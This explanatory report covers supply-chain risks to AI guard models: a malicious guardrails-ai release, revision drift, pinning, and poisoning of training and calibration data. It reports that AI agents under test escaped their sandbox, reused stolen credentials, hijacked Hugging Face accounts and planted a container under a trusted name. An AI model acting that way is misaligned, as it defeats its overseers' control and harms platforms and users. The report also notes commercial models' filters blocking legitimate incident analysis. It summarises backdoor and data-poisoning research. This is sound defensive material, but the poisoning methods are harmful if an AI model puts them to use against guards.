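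Gurucul does not explain how the thief got the token. According to OSV's entry *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), which is based on information from Google's open-source security team, the malicious package steals credentials and then uses them to try to spread to every package it can reach. The token may therefore have come from an earlier victim of the same campaign, but no one has confirmed this.

GitHub's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026), a copy of Guardrails AI's advisory, puts the upload at about 6 p.m. Pacific time and the discovery about two hours later. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) is consistent with this, since its update at about 03:05 UTC on 12 May already lists the package as compromised. The timeline below is in UTC, the standard time that many servers use for their logs.

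| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May, about 01:00 | The attacker publishes version 0.10.1 |
| 12 May, about 03:00 | Security researchers have identified it as malicious |
| 12 May, 05:49 | A public database of malicious packages lists it |
| During 12 May | PyPI quarantines the project, and Guardrails AI publishes its advisory |
| 13 May, 21:00 | Deadline for users to replace their keys to two Guardrails AI services |
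| 19 May | A reviewed version of the advisory appears in a widely used database |
| 5 June | The US government's vulnerability database lists the incident |

Guardrails AI warned users who had installed version 0.10.1 "on May 11", which was the correct date in California. In UTC, the whole period between publication and discovery fell on 12 May, so an operator who searched UTC logs for 11 May would have found nothing and might have stopped looking.

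Discovery took just two hours, but a company that relied only on the US government's database for security alerts would have waited more than three weeks for one. The attacker could have used stolen credentials throughout that time.

Guards do not seem to have been the target. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) links the attack to the group TeamPCP, which hit packages from several companies in the same campaign. Most of these packages have nothing to do with AI safety. One was `mistralai`, the official software for using Mistral's services from Python. It is separate from the company's guard, Shieldstral. SafeDep noticed that the malicious `mistralai` version had no matching release in Mistral's public source code. Automatically checking package releases against the public source code could catch some fakes, but not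 one from an attacker who can also write to the source repository.

#### Recovering from the malicious version

Guardrails AI told users to return to version 0.10.0. It told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised, replace every credential it could reach, and check their GitHub accounts for unfamiliar repositories and automated jobs. OSV describes the malicious code as trying to stay on the machine, so it might have survived the package's removal.

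The company also reported that it had seen no requests to its own systems from the malicious version, and no evidence that user data had left through them. This does not rule out theft, because the malicious code could steal passwords from a customer's server without contacting Guardrails AI, and the company could not see what left customers' servers by other routes.

Later advice was inconsistent. By 5 June the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed the new version 0.10.2 as safe, but GitHub's entry, updated on 9 June, still listed no clean version newer than 0.10.1. Both recommended 0.10.0, so neither put anyone in danger, but an operator who read only the GitHub entry would have stayed on an old version longer than necessary.

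#### What the quarantine did to users' guards

When PyPI's administrators quarantine a project, ordinary installation commands can no longer find any version of it, and its owner cannot change it. The quarantine on 12 May hid both the malicious 0.10.1 and the clean 0.10.0. Users who had pinned their version to 0.10.0, as Guardrails AI advised, could not install it from PyPI until the quarantine ended.

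PyPI's maintainers had foreseen this. In *Project Quarantine* (2024), they explain that most malware reports concern projects that are malicious from the start. They considered quarantining single releases but put it off because an established project with one bad release was a "rare edge case". This fit the figures at the time, when administrators had quarantined about 140 projects in some five months and only one had been restored. Quarantining a whole project was also quick, which mattered because PyPI had one full-time security employee and its administrators often had to act from a phone at night or at weekends. Previously, they deleted projects outright, which was almost impossible to undo.

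Disabling a whole project, however, can cause problems when many products depend on the library. As a workaround, Guardrails AI told users to install version 0.10.0 directly from its GitHub repository, a copy the company said was clean. Users had to rely on that assurance, though they had some reason to doubt it because the attacker had got in through a stolen GitHub token.

None of the public advisories describes what users' guards did while the library was unavailable, but the way servers install software suggests what happened. Servers that were already running kept their installed copy, as did those started from a prebuilt container that included the library. Servers that install their packages at every start could not have obtained it. Operators often start new servers when traffic rises, so the failure would have come when the product was busiest.

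The result would have depended on the application. A Python program normally stops with an error if a library it needs is missing, so many applications would have failed closed by default. An application written to continue without the library would have failed open. An engineer who read about the malicious package might also have removed the library and let the product run overnight without its checks. Users who missed the deadline for new keys faced a further interruption, as Guardrails AI had warned.

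This case therefore involved two of the three harms. Malicious code could run wherever someone used version 0.10.1, and the library became unavailable for new installations, although the public accounts do not describe an actual outage. GitHub, Gurucul and OSV do not mention any changed verdicts. This is only modest evidence that no verdict changed, because such changes are hard to notice and the investigators were looking mainly for stolen credentials.

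### A breach of the hub

An attacker who controls the hub can serve a fake file under a publisher's real name and account without stealing the publisher's credentials. This exposes every publisher on the hub at once.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes that month's break-in by an AI agent system. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

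On 21 July, OpenAI said it had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out of it and went to Hugging Face to look for material to help with the test. OpenAI made the connection when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

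Hugging Face gave a firmer assurance about its own software than about the models it hosts. It had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but for public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), it had found no evidence of tampering. The difference is understandable, since the hub holds millions of other people's models and Hugging Face cannot easily tell whether each change to them was legitimate. An operator who recorded the hashes of a guard's files before July can check the current files against them instead of relying on the company's search.

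The agents apparently left public models alone, but they were after test answers, and replacing a guard model would not have helped them. Operators can therefore infer little from this about what a hostile group would do with similar access. OpenAI reports that the agents changed code in one of Hugging Face's private repositories, and that the change never reached a release. It remains unclear whether their access would have let them rewrite a public model.

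#### Exposed tokens and the September reports

The agents also used tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI, on 10 July one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform. An attacker with such a token for a guard publisher's account could replace the guard under its real name without breaking into Hugging Face. Neither company has said that any of the accounts belonged to a guard publisher.

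Two months later, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story of 16 September, reported that this had begun earlier, with OpenAI's agents hijacking user accounts and probing the site as early as May. *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), an account of the reporting by the Chinese news agency 财联社, adds that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that the agents took over two accounts on 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers saw no evidence that this led to a breach.

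OpenAI replied that its incident report in August had already disclosed the events of 13 May. That report describes an agent using one exposed token that day to look for a file. It also describes agents finding six more tokens on 26 May and using them to create a repository on the hub. It describes less activity on 13 May than Wiedermann-Moeller does, and the researchers thought the activity went beyond what OpenAI had published. OpenAI said it had told Hugging Face privately about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found. Both sides said they had found no link between the May probing and the July breach.

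Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the much larger incident if it had noticed this behaviour in May. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. For guard operators, the more useful lesson may be that someone else can control an account for months before anyone says so publicly, so a publisher that has not announced a problem may have one it hasn't found.

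#### Guards that blocked the investigation

Hugging Face's investigators first tried using leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on Hugging Face's own machines.

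Nobody had tampered with those safety systems, but their false positives hindered people who were trying to find out whether the world's main model hub was still trustworthy. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. Preparing early matters because a breach of the hub is a poor time to download a new model from it.

#### Copies inside the company

A company that keeps its own copies of models and packages depends less on a public hub, but its internal store can suffer the same kind of failure. In a separate episode that July, OpenAI's agents placed their own container image in the company's internal store under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute. An operator who keeps guard files in an internal store should therefore restrict which people and software, including AI agents, can write to it.

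The agents ran code on the hub's machines and took credentials, but no one has reported that the breach caused any guard to run malicious code, give wrong verdicts or become unavailable.

### What downloads, likes and familiar names can show

People choose between unfamiliar models by looking at what others have chosen. This is often sensible, since many users are likely to find an obvious fault eventually. But popularity is weak evidence of a model's origin, because it reflects how people used a name in the past and doesn't show who made the file now published under it.

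The fake Privacy Filter shows how easily an attacker can inflate a model's popularity. A few hundred accounts and a burst of automatic downloads put it at the top of the trending list, where the false figures could attract real users. Its rapid rise should have prompted suspicion, but genuine new models from OpenAI also rise rapidly, which is one reason they are attractive to imitate.

The popularity of `guardrails-ai` was real. The project had gained its users through years of honest releases, so they had reason to trust the malicious version the evening it appeared. Stealing the credentials for a widely used package is also more useful to an attacker, because more machines will install the next version. A high download count can therefore make a package less likely to be a lookalike but more likely to be attacked through stolen credentials.

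When a newcomer reuses a name, the new page starts with no likes, and the page that Saraf and Balassiano created showed none. A visitor would have noticed that a supposedly established model had no following. But most downloads of a working guard come from programs, which load the model by name without visiting its page.

A link from the maker's website to a repository is better evidence that the repository is real than its popularity numbers. It is also much harder to fake than a link from the repository to the maker, which anyone can add. The fake Privacy Filter of May 2026, for example, linked to OpenAI's real documentation. Operators should start at the maker's site and follow its link to the hub, rather than start from a search or a trending list. This takes a minute and would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter. It can fail if the maker's page is old and someone else now controls the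 name it links to.

The following table compares the checks that a person can make without examining the files.

| Check | Lookalike name | Reused name | Stolen credentials | Breached hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the publisher's name closely | Can expose it | No help | No help | No help |
| Follow a link from the maker's own site | Exposes it | No help if the link uses the abandoned name | No help | No help |
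| Look at downloads and likes | Misleading if the attacker inflates them | A sudden fall to zero is a warning | Misleading, because earlier versions earned them | Misleading, for the same reason |
| Ask how long the account has existed | Often a warning | May be a warning | No help | No help |

These checks give almost no help in the cases in the last two columns because they concern the publisher, who is genuine in both. To detect such a substitution, an operator needs a check on the files themselves, such as a hash recorded earlier or a signature made with a key the attacker does not hold. A signature gives less protection if the same automated jobs have access to both the signing key and the publishing credentials, because an attacker who steals one may be able to use the other.

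## Revision drift and pinning

Revision drift is any change in the files that a fixed model name delivers, whether or not an attacker caused it. Many programs download a model from a hub by name and load whatever arrives, without checking it against an earlier hash that could expose a substituted file. If the publisher changes the files under that name, a guard can behave differently after a restart even though the company running it has changed nothing. The usual defence is pinning, which means requiring one exact revision instead of the newest.

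### How a name leads to files

A download request to Hugging Face specifies a repository and a revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash. A branch is a named line of work in the repository, and its name always points to the newest commit. Each time the publisher saves a change to the default branch, `main`, that name moves to the new commit. A tag, such as `v1.0`, is a label that normally stays on one commit, but the publisher can delete it and put the same label on a different commit.

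Branches and tags are mutable references, which means that what they point to can change. A commit hash is immutable because changing the files produces a different hash.

According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, a program that names no revision gets the latest version on `main`. The difference in the code is small:

```python
# whatever is newest on main today
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-org/example-guard")

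# one exact commit
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-org/example-guard",
                          revision="<full 40-character hash>")
```

The hash has to be complete. A seven-character short form, such as the 622cd58 of the OpenGuardrails repository, does not work.

An operator who has never pinned a guard can still find out which revision a machine last downloaded. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a text file that the download software keeps for each branch or tag. The file contains the commit hash that the branch or tag pointed to at the last download, and the model's files are in a folder named after that hash. When a program requests the latest version and a file has changed, the software downloads the new file and keeps the old one, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. The earlier revision may therefore still be on the disk, unless someone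 has cleared the cache or the server starts with an empty one.

Drift reaches servers at different times. Suppose a company runs ten copies of its guard, and the publisher updates `main` on a Tuesday. Copies that started on Monday still have the old weights in memory, while those that start on Wednesday load the new ones. The same message may then pass or fail depending on which copy checks it.

A single copy of the model can end up with files from two revisions. According to an answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the function for downloading a whole repository looks up the commit hash once and takes every file from that commit. The function for downloading single files generally does not keep later requests on the same commit. If the publisher updates the repository between two requests, the guard could load a new tokenizer with old weights.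 This is unlikely because the downloads usually happen close together, and specifying the commit hash prevents it.

### Malicious replacement and ordinary drift

An attacker with a publisher's credentials can add a commit with malicious files to `main`, and every user who hasn't pinned an earlier commit receives them at the next download. Pinning also helps when a stranger takes over an abandoned account name, because the stranger's repository does not contain the old commit, so the download fails. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends pinning for models with custom code, because the code may have changed since the user last looked at it.

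Publishers also change files for legitimate reasons. They retrain weights to catch new jailbreaks, fix errors in a tokenizer, or rewrite a chat template to suit a newer library. Operators receive these changes the same way they would receive an attack, and the changes can do some of the same harm, such as altering the guard's verdicts.

Software on the operator's own machine can also switch the files. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a test in which the developers of Tantular Cyber, a security analyser that runs locally, compared its model with others served by Ollama. When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it ran an automatic compatibility update that switched their names to new weight files mid-test, so only the first requests used the old files. One of the new files was identical to Tantular's own weights, so part of the comparison had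 measured a model against itself. The developers had recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so their original report listed files that Ollama had stopped using partway through.

#### Hosted services

Customers of a hosted moderation service have less control, because the provider can change the model, the policy or the threshold without changing the model's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI providers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes to the models they serve. All nine providers offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one fixed version. Two listed which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

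Most of the providers published release notes, but only two of the nine flagged safety-relevant changes in them. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one used in the published safety tests. Some individual scores are debatable because one person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The study covers general-purpose models, and a provider may treat its moderation service differently.

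Choosing a dated model version may not keep the content filter around it from changing. None of the nine providers tied its content policy to a particular model version. By default, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI models behind a content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply, so the same model can refuse different requests on the two services. Fixed hosted versions are technically possible, however. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

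Changes in scores are a particular problem for moderation. Suppose a provider retrains its classifier, and a threatening message that used to score 0.55 now scores 0.45. A customer with a threshold of 0.5 starts letting the message through, although neither the customer's code nor the service's name has changed. If the provider applies the threshold itself and returns only a label, the customer cannot see that the score changed or correct for it. Before relying on such a service, a customer should ask whether the provider announces changes to scores and thresholds, and how long it keeps the previous version running.

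### The same threshold with a new revision

An operator could miss a serious change, as in this invented example. The operator tests revision A of a guard on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages. The publisher then replaces revision A with revision B, and the operator repeats the test at the same threshold.

| | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 940 | 870 |
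| Harmful messages missed | 60 | 130 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Total errors | 160 | 170 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct:

A: (940 + 9,900) / 11,000 = 98.55%

B: (870 + 9,960) / 11,000 = 98.45%

An operator who looks only at accuracy sees about 98.5% both times, even though the guard now misses more than twice as many harmful messages. Accuracy barely changes because both kinds of error count equally, so 60 fewer false positives almost offset the 70 extra misses.

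Accuracy could be even more misleading in live traffic, where harmful messages are usually rarer than in a test set. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and each revision keeps its error rates. In a million messages, A misses 60 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones, while B misses 130 and wrongly flags 3,996. Accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.6% even though the misses more than double. Users complain less because the guard refuses fewer harmless requests, so the operator may well think the update was an improvement. One clue is the drop in total flags from 10,930 to 4,866, which is large enough to warrant an investigation even if nobody has complained.

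B may be no worse a guard than A and just give lower scores, in which case the old threshold is too high for it. To find out, the operator can lower the threshold until B catches 940 of the harmful messages, as A did, and count the false positives again. If there are fewer than 100, B is the better guard at that detection rate.

The totals also don't show which messages A and B handled differently. B's net loss of 70 could mean that it misses 100 messages A caught and catches 30 that A missed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research in which updated models failed on individual items they had previously handled correctly, even though their overall scores improved. If most of the 100 newly missed messages were about self-harm, a service for teenagers would have good reason to reject the update regardless of the totals.

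### How publishers label changes, and how few users pin

Hugging Face has no official version numbering system for language models, so publishers put versions in the models' names. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues studied 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices (*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, 2024). For 40.87% of changes to weight files, neither the version in the name nor the documentation reflected the change. In ordinary software, a new major version number warns users that an update may break something. Among these models, major versions averaged 31 changes and minor versions 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. An operator therefore cannot rely on the name to decide whether a new revision needs testing.

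Announcements elsewhere can mislead too, because many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the finished model on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models, with 904 variants on Hugging Face. Changes on GitHub took 15.82 days on average to reach Hugging Face, and some never did. These figures are approximate, because the study matched activity by timing rather than tracing each change between sites. Still, an operator who reads on GitHub that a guard has been fixed should check the commit history on Hugging Face before assuming the download includes the fix.

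Few open-source projects pin the models they download. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 fairly popular projects that use downloaded models, as their code stood in February 2024. Only 47 (12%) named a model version. The study counted tags as versions, so the share naming a commit hash may be even lower. In 236 projects, only the source code mentioned the models, so a company that checked just the configuration files and documentation would not learn which models those projects download.

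*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 692 open-source projects for poor practices in code that calls language models. The most common was calling a model by a name that can later refer to a different version, which the tool found in 381 projects (55%). On files labelled by hand, 13% of the tool's warnings about this practice were wrong, and it missed 14% of the real cases. The 55% is compatible with the 12% from Yasmin and colleagues because a project can pin one model and leave another unpinned, and the two samples differ in age and in the kinds of model they use.

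Developers also seem to do little to check the models they load. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that of 16,977 Hugging Face models Protect AI had flagged as unsafe, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in the code of at least one project. They then looked for recurring patterns in how Python programs used the models, and found none in which the code verified where a model came from. Most flagged models are probably harmless, and a check that only a few careful developers make would not appear as a recurring pattern. Still, many projects evidently use models despite warnings on the hub.

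Tracing a change back to its origin is harder when a guard is built on another guard. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 people who use models and found that 31.4% trace a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. Only about 5% of the users invited took part, and they may well be more careful than average. Those who do look often find gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) analysed 317,133 models and found that publishers had left more than half of the fields for the licence and the method of reuse empty. The method of reuse records whether a model is, for example, a retrained or compressed version of its parent.

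These studies cover models in general and give no separate figures for guards. Many operators get a guard through a library that downloads the model for them, so the library's developers decide whether to pin it. An operator can check whether the library's code specifies a revision when it loads the model. A library can also enforce pinning. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry*, from a library for searching documents, contains a list of approved revisions. By default, the program stops with an error if someone requests a model that isn't on the list. If a developer turns this off, the program logs a warning and uses `main`.

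### What a full pin covers

Adding a commit hash to one command fixes only part of a guard. The other parts need pins of their own.

| Part of the guard | How to pin it | What can happen without the pin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, configuration and template | The repository's full commit hash, in every command that loads one of them | A new tokenizer or template arrives and changes the verdicts |
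| Code in another repository | That repository's own commit hash | The publisher of the code changes what runs on the server |
| Software packages, including the packages they depend on | An exact version and a file hash for each | A new release changes the results or contains malicious code |
| Container | The hash of its contents, not a label such as `latest` | The same label delivers a different container |
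| Threshold and policy text | A saved copy with its own version history | A colleague edits a setting and the guard's files show no change |
| Hosted model | A dated version, if the provider offers one | The provider moves the name to a new model |

Programs often load the tokenizer and the weights with separate commands, so it's easy to pin one and forget the other. It's also easy to overlook any Python code that the model's configuration file points to in a different repository. The model's commit hash fixes the pointer but not the code, so the Transformers library has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for pinning the code.

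Package indexes have had longer than newer registries to deal with contents that change under the same name. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that they responded to repeated attacks by preventing changes to released versions, recording where packages came from, and warning about withdrawn releases. Requiring an exact version protected users in the `guardrails-ai` attack, since a server that required version 0.10.0 would not have installed the malicious 0.10.1. Not all newer registries have adopted these protections. The same paper surveyed a registry of servers that give AI models access to outside tools and found that 40.6% of the servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier.

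A pin also relies on the hub to return the requested commit. Someone who controls the hub could send different files, and only comparing them with file hashes saved earlier would reveal the substitution.

### What pinning costs

Pinning blocks good changes along with bad ones. For example, an operator who had pinned an older version of Transformers would not have received Hugging Face's unannounced fix for the configuration-file flaw. Similarly, if a publisher retrains a guard to recognise a new kind of jailbreak, operators who stay on the old revision will continue to miss it.

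Pinning a bad revision keeps it in use. This happens most easily with containers, which include their own copy of the model. Nguyen and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads that Protect AI had flagged because its pickle file could run code. They found references to the model in 449 repositories, five of which distributed production containers with the model inside. Those containers would still have it even if Hugging Face removed it.

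Pinning to a commit hash ensures that an operator won't silently receive the wrong files, but the pinned files can still become unavailable. A publisher can delete a repository or rewrite its history, a hub can disable a repository after a complaint, and a package index can quarantine a whole project, as PyPI did with `guardrails-ai`.

Providers decide when to retire hosted model versions. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Pinning a hosted model therefore gives customers time to prepare for a change, but they cannot put it off indefinitely.

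### A private mirror and tested updates

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing each update before using it and keeping the approved revisions of the guard, its packages and its containers in an internal store, called a private mirror. Servers download only from the mirror, so they can still start if a public repository is deleted or a package is quarantined. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* gives similar advice to researchers.

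The 2026 paper recommends recording a model's download date and source and, if the licence allows, keeping a copy that could be shared later.

Storage is cheap by comparison with the other costs. At about 10 gigabytes for a guard such as OpenGuardrails, ten old revisions take up 100 gigabytes. Most of the work is in testing updates, which could go as follows:

1. An isolated job downloads the new revision by its full commit hash, records the hash of every file, and places the files in the mirror. The guard's servers can read the mirror but not write to it.
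2. Someone compares the new template and configuration with the old ones line by line. These files are short, and an unexplained change in them is a reason to stop.
3. Both revisions judge the same test messages at the current threshold. The operator compares misses and false positives separately, for each category of harm, and reads the messages on which the verdicts differ.
4. If the scores have shifted, the operator chooses a new threshold and repeats the test with messages that played no part in choosing it.
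5. The new revision runs beside the old one on live traffic for a few days, but only the old one's verdicts count. People review a sample of the disagreements.
6. The gateway switches to the new revision, and the old one stays ready in case of problems.

In the example of revisions A and B, the third step would have revealed the 70 extra misses before they affected any users. This works only if the test includes enough harmful messages. With 100 instead of 1,000, the same rates would give about 6 misses for A and 13 for B, and that gap could be partly due to which messages happened to be in the test.

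The operator should also save every individual verdict and record the files' hashes before and after the test. Tantular Cyber's developers could not reproduce a 57% result they had published. They had not kept the individual outputs, and the code version named in their records did not yet exist when the test began.

Pinning the library and the model separately lets the operator update them on different schedules. A library fix that stops an attacker from running code on the server is urgent, and the operator can release it the same day if the guard still gives the same verdicts on the test messages. New weights can usually wait for the full procedure. The operator also has to check for fixes regularly, because a mirror does not fetch them automatically. The current revision needs retesting on recent messages even when the publisher has released nothing new.

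A small company may not have the staff for all six steps. Pinning the guard and keeping a local copy takes perhaps an afternoon and prevents unexpected changes. If the company can add only one more step, it should run the comparison on test messages, because neither pinning nor copying would have revealed that B misses more than A.

Customers of a hosted service cannot hold back an update, but they can detect one by sending the same few hundred test messages every day and comparing the scores. If the scores shift, they learn of the change within a day, though the new version will already have been scoring live messages. Customers should first check that their contract allows this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly do so, mostly through clauses about competing products, although a customer checking its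 own moderation is an unlikely target for such a clause.

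## Tampering with training and calibration data

Pinning keeps a guard model as it was when the operator tested it. If someone had already corrupted its training data, the pinned copy has the same fault, and its hash still matches. Similarly, saving a threshold carefully doesn't correct it if the operator calculated it from corrupted examples.

Data poisoning means corrupting training or calibration examples to change how a model behaves. In a guard model, it causes wrong verdicts. Safe file formats and isolated servers do not prevent it because it involves no malicious code.

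### From labelled examples to a threshold

To train a guard, a developer collects messages and labels each one harmful or harmless. The training software runs the model on a message, compares its output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. After many thousands of adjustments, the model gives high scores to messages that resemble the harmful examples, including messages it was not trained on. If the labels are wrong for some kind of message, the model tends to learn the mistake.

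The threshold comes later. The developer or operator runs the finished guard on calibration data, a separate set of labelled examples, and picks a threshold based on the scores. One common method starts from α, the share of harmless messages that the operator is willing to flag by mistake. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define the threshold this way:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of the harmless calibration examples

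If α is 1% and there are 10,000 harmless examples, the operator sorts their scores and sets the threshold so that exactly 100 are above it.

Many operators skip this step and use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, found that this is often a poor choice. Two of the guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had the best balance between misses and false positives at around 0.1.

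Some guards produce scores that leave little room for calibration. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons before it answers and gives 99.8% of messages a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, the guard's recall (the share of harmful messages it catches) fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

### Changed scores and changed thresholds

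Suppose a threatening message scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.50, so the guard flags it. Poisoned training data could let the message through by lowering its score to 0.41. Poisoned calibration data would leave the score at 0.62 but could let the message through by raising the threshold to 0.70.

Poisoned training data and poisoned calibration data require different repairs. If the training data was poisoned, the developer has to find the bad examples and retrain the guard. If only the calibration data is bad, the guard itself is sound, and the operator can recalculate the threshold from clean examples. To find out which repair is needed, the operator can score a few hundred trusted messages with the current revision of the guard and an earlier one. If the scores agree but the threshold has changed, the calibration data is the likely cause.

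Poisoning calibration data is also a less targeted attack than poisoning training data. A single threshold applies to every message, so moving it makes the guard stricter or more lenient overall. Poisoned training data can change the guard's verdicts on one subject or phrase without affecting others.

A few calibration examples can have a large effect. If a guard is meant to flag 1% of harmless messages, its threshold depends on the 100 highest-scoring examples out of 10,000 labelled harmless. Suppose labellers mistakenly mark 40 harmful messages as harmless, and all 40 score high enough to be among those 100. This raises the threshold, so the guard flags only about 0.6% of genuinely harmless messages. The operator believes the rate is 1%, and the guard misses more harmful messages than it should. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) analyses deliberate tampering, in which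 an attacker can alter a limited number of calibration examples, and calculates a cautious threshold that allows for the worst case.

Small changes to the threshold can greatly affect how many attacks of a particular kind are detected. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in the internal signals of the main model. With one detector on Llama 2, a change in the threshold that raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% also raised detection of one family of jailbreaks from 11.4% to 100%. The jailbreaks in that family had similar scores, so a small change moved most of them across the threshold.

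Several of these detectors also depend on reference data, a stored collection of harmful and harmless examples. In some of them, replacing the stored examples changes the scores without retraining a language model. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of one detector's 800 harmful reference examples with ones resembling the jailbreak family it had been missing. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral's model, the same kind of replacement cut detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, even though the new examples were chosen to resemble attacks the detector should catch. Reference data therefore needs the same protection as training data.

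### Why outsiders' text gets into training sets

Developers retrain guards because people keep finding jailbreaks that the guards miss. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) describes a procedure called Rapid Response. After a person or a check of the main model's answer catches a jailbreak that got past the guard, a language model writes variations on it, and the developer retrains the guard on them. Anthropic uses this approach in its ASL-3 safeguards, stricter protections it introduced in 2025.

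The person who wrote the jailbreak has therefore also supplied training material. Developers can't avoid this by using only examples written in-house, because the procedure is meant to learn from attacks their own staff did not think of.

Huang and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the training data for an update to Llama Guard 4 could make the guard flag up to 100% of harmless messages of a targeted kind or, in a separate attack, miss up to 96% of jailbreaks.

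Spam filters also learn from messages that strangers send, so they had this problem long before guard models existed. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages for SpamBayes, an open-source filter, could make it useless. An attacker could also stop a chosen person from receiving particular emails. Bursztein (2018), who then led Google's anti-abuse research, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that data poisoning was happening in practice. Bursztein wrote that attackers most often tried to pollute the training data to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and what it rejects.

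None of the studies or incident reports discussed here describes a real case of tampering with a guard model's calibration data. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies usually keep the data in private storage, and a badly placed threshold looks much the same whether an attacker or a careless colleague caused it. However, the attackers in the public cases from 2026 were mostly after passwords and keys, and someone who had broken into a company's storage might well prefer to steal those.

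### How much poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes the effect of a few bad examples. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran each combination three times. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

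Using 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, but it failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. A model with 13 billion parameters was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as one with 600 million, but the attack still worked on it.

The same researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the later training stage in which developers usually turn a general model into a guard. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a certain phrase was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

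These were general language models, and nobody has shown that the same numbers apply to guards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the safety training that normally follows, though in one of their experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Still, their results are a good reason to limit outside material by number instead of by percentage. In a set of 100,000 examples, a 1% limit allows up to 1,000 outside examples.

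#### When clean data makes poisoning worse

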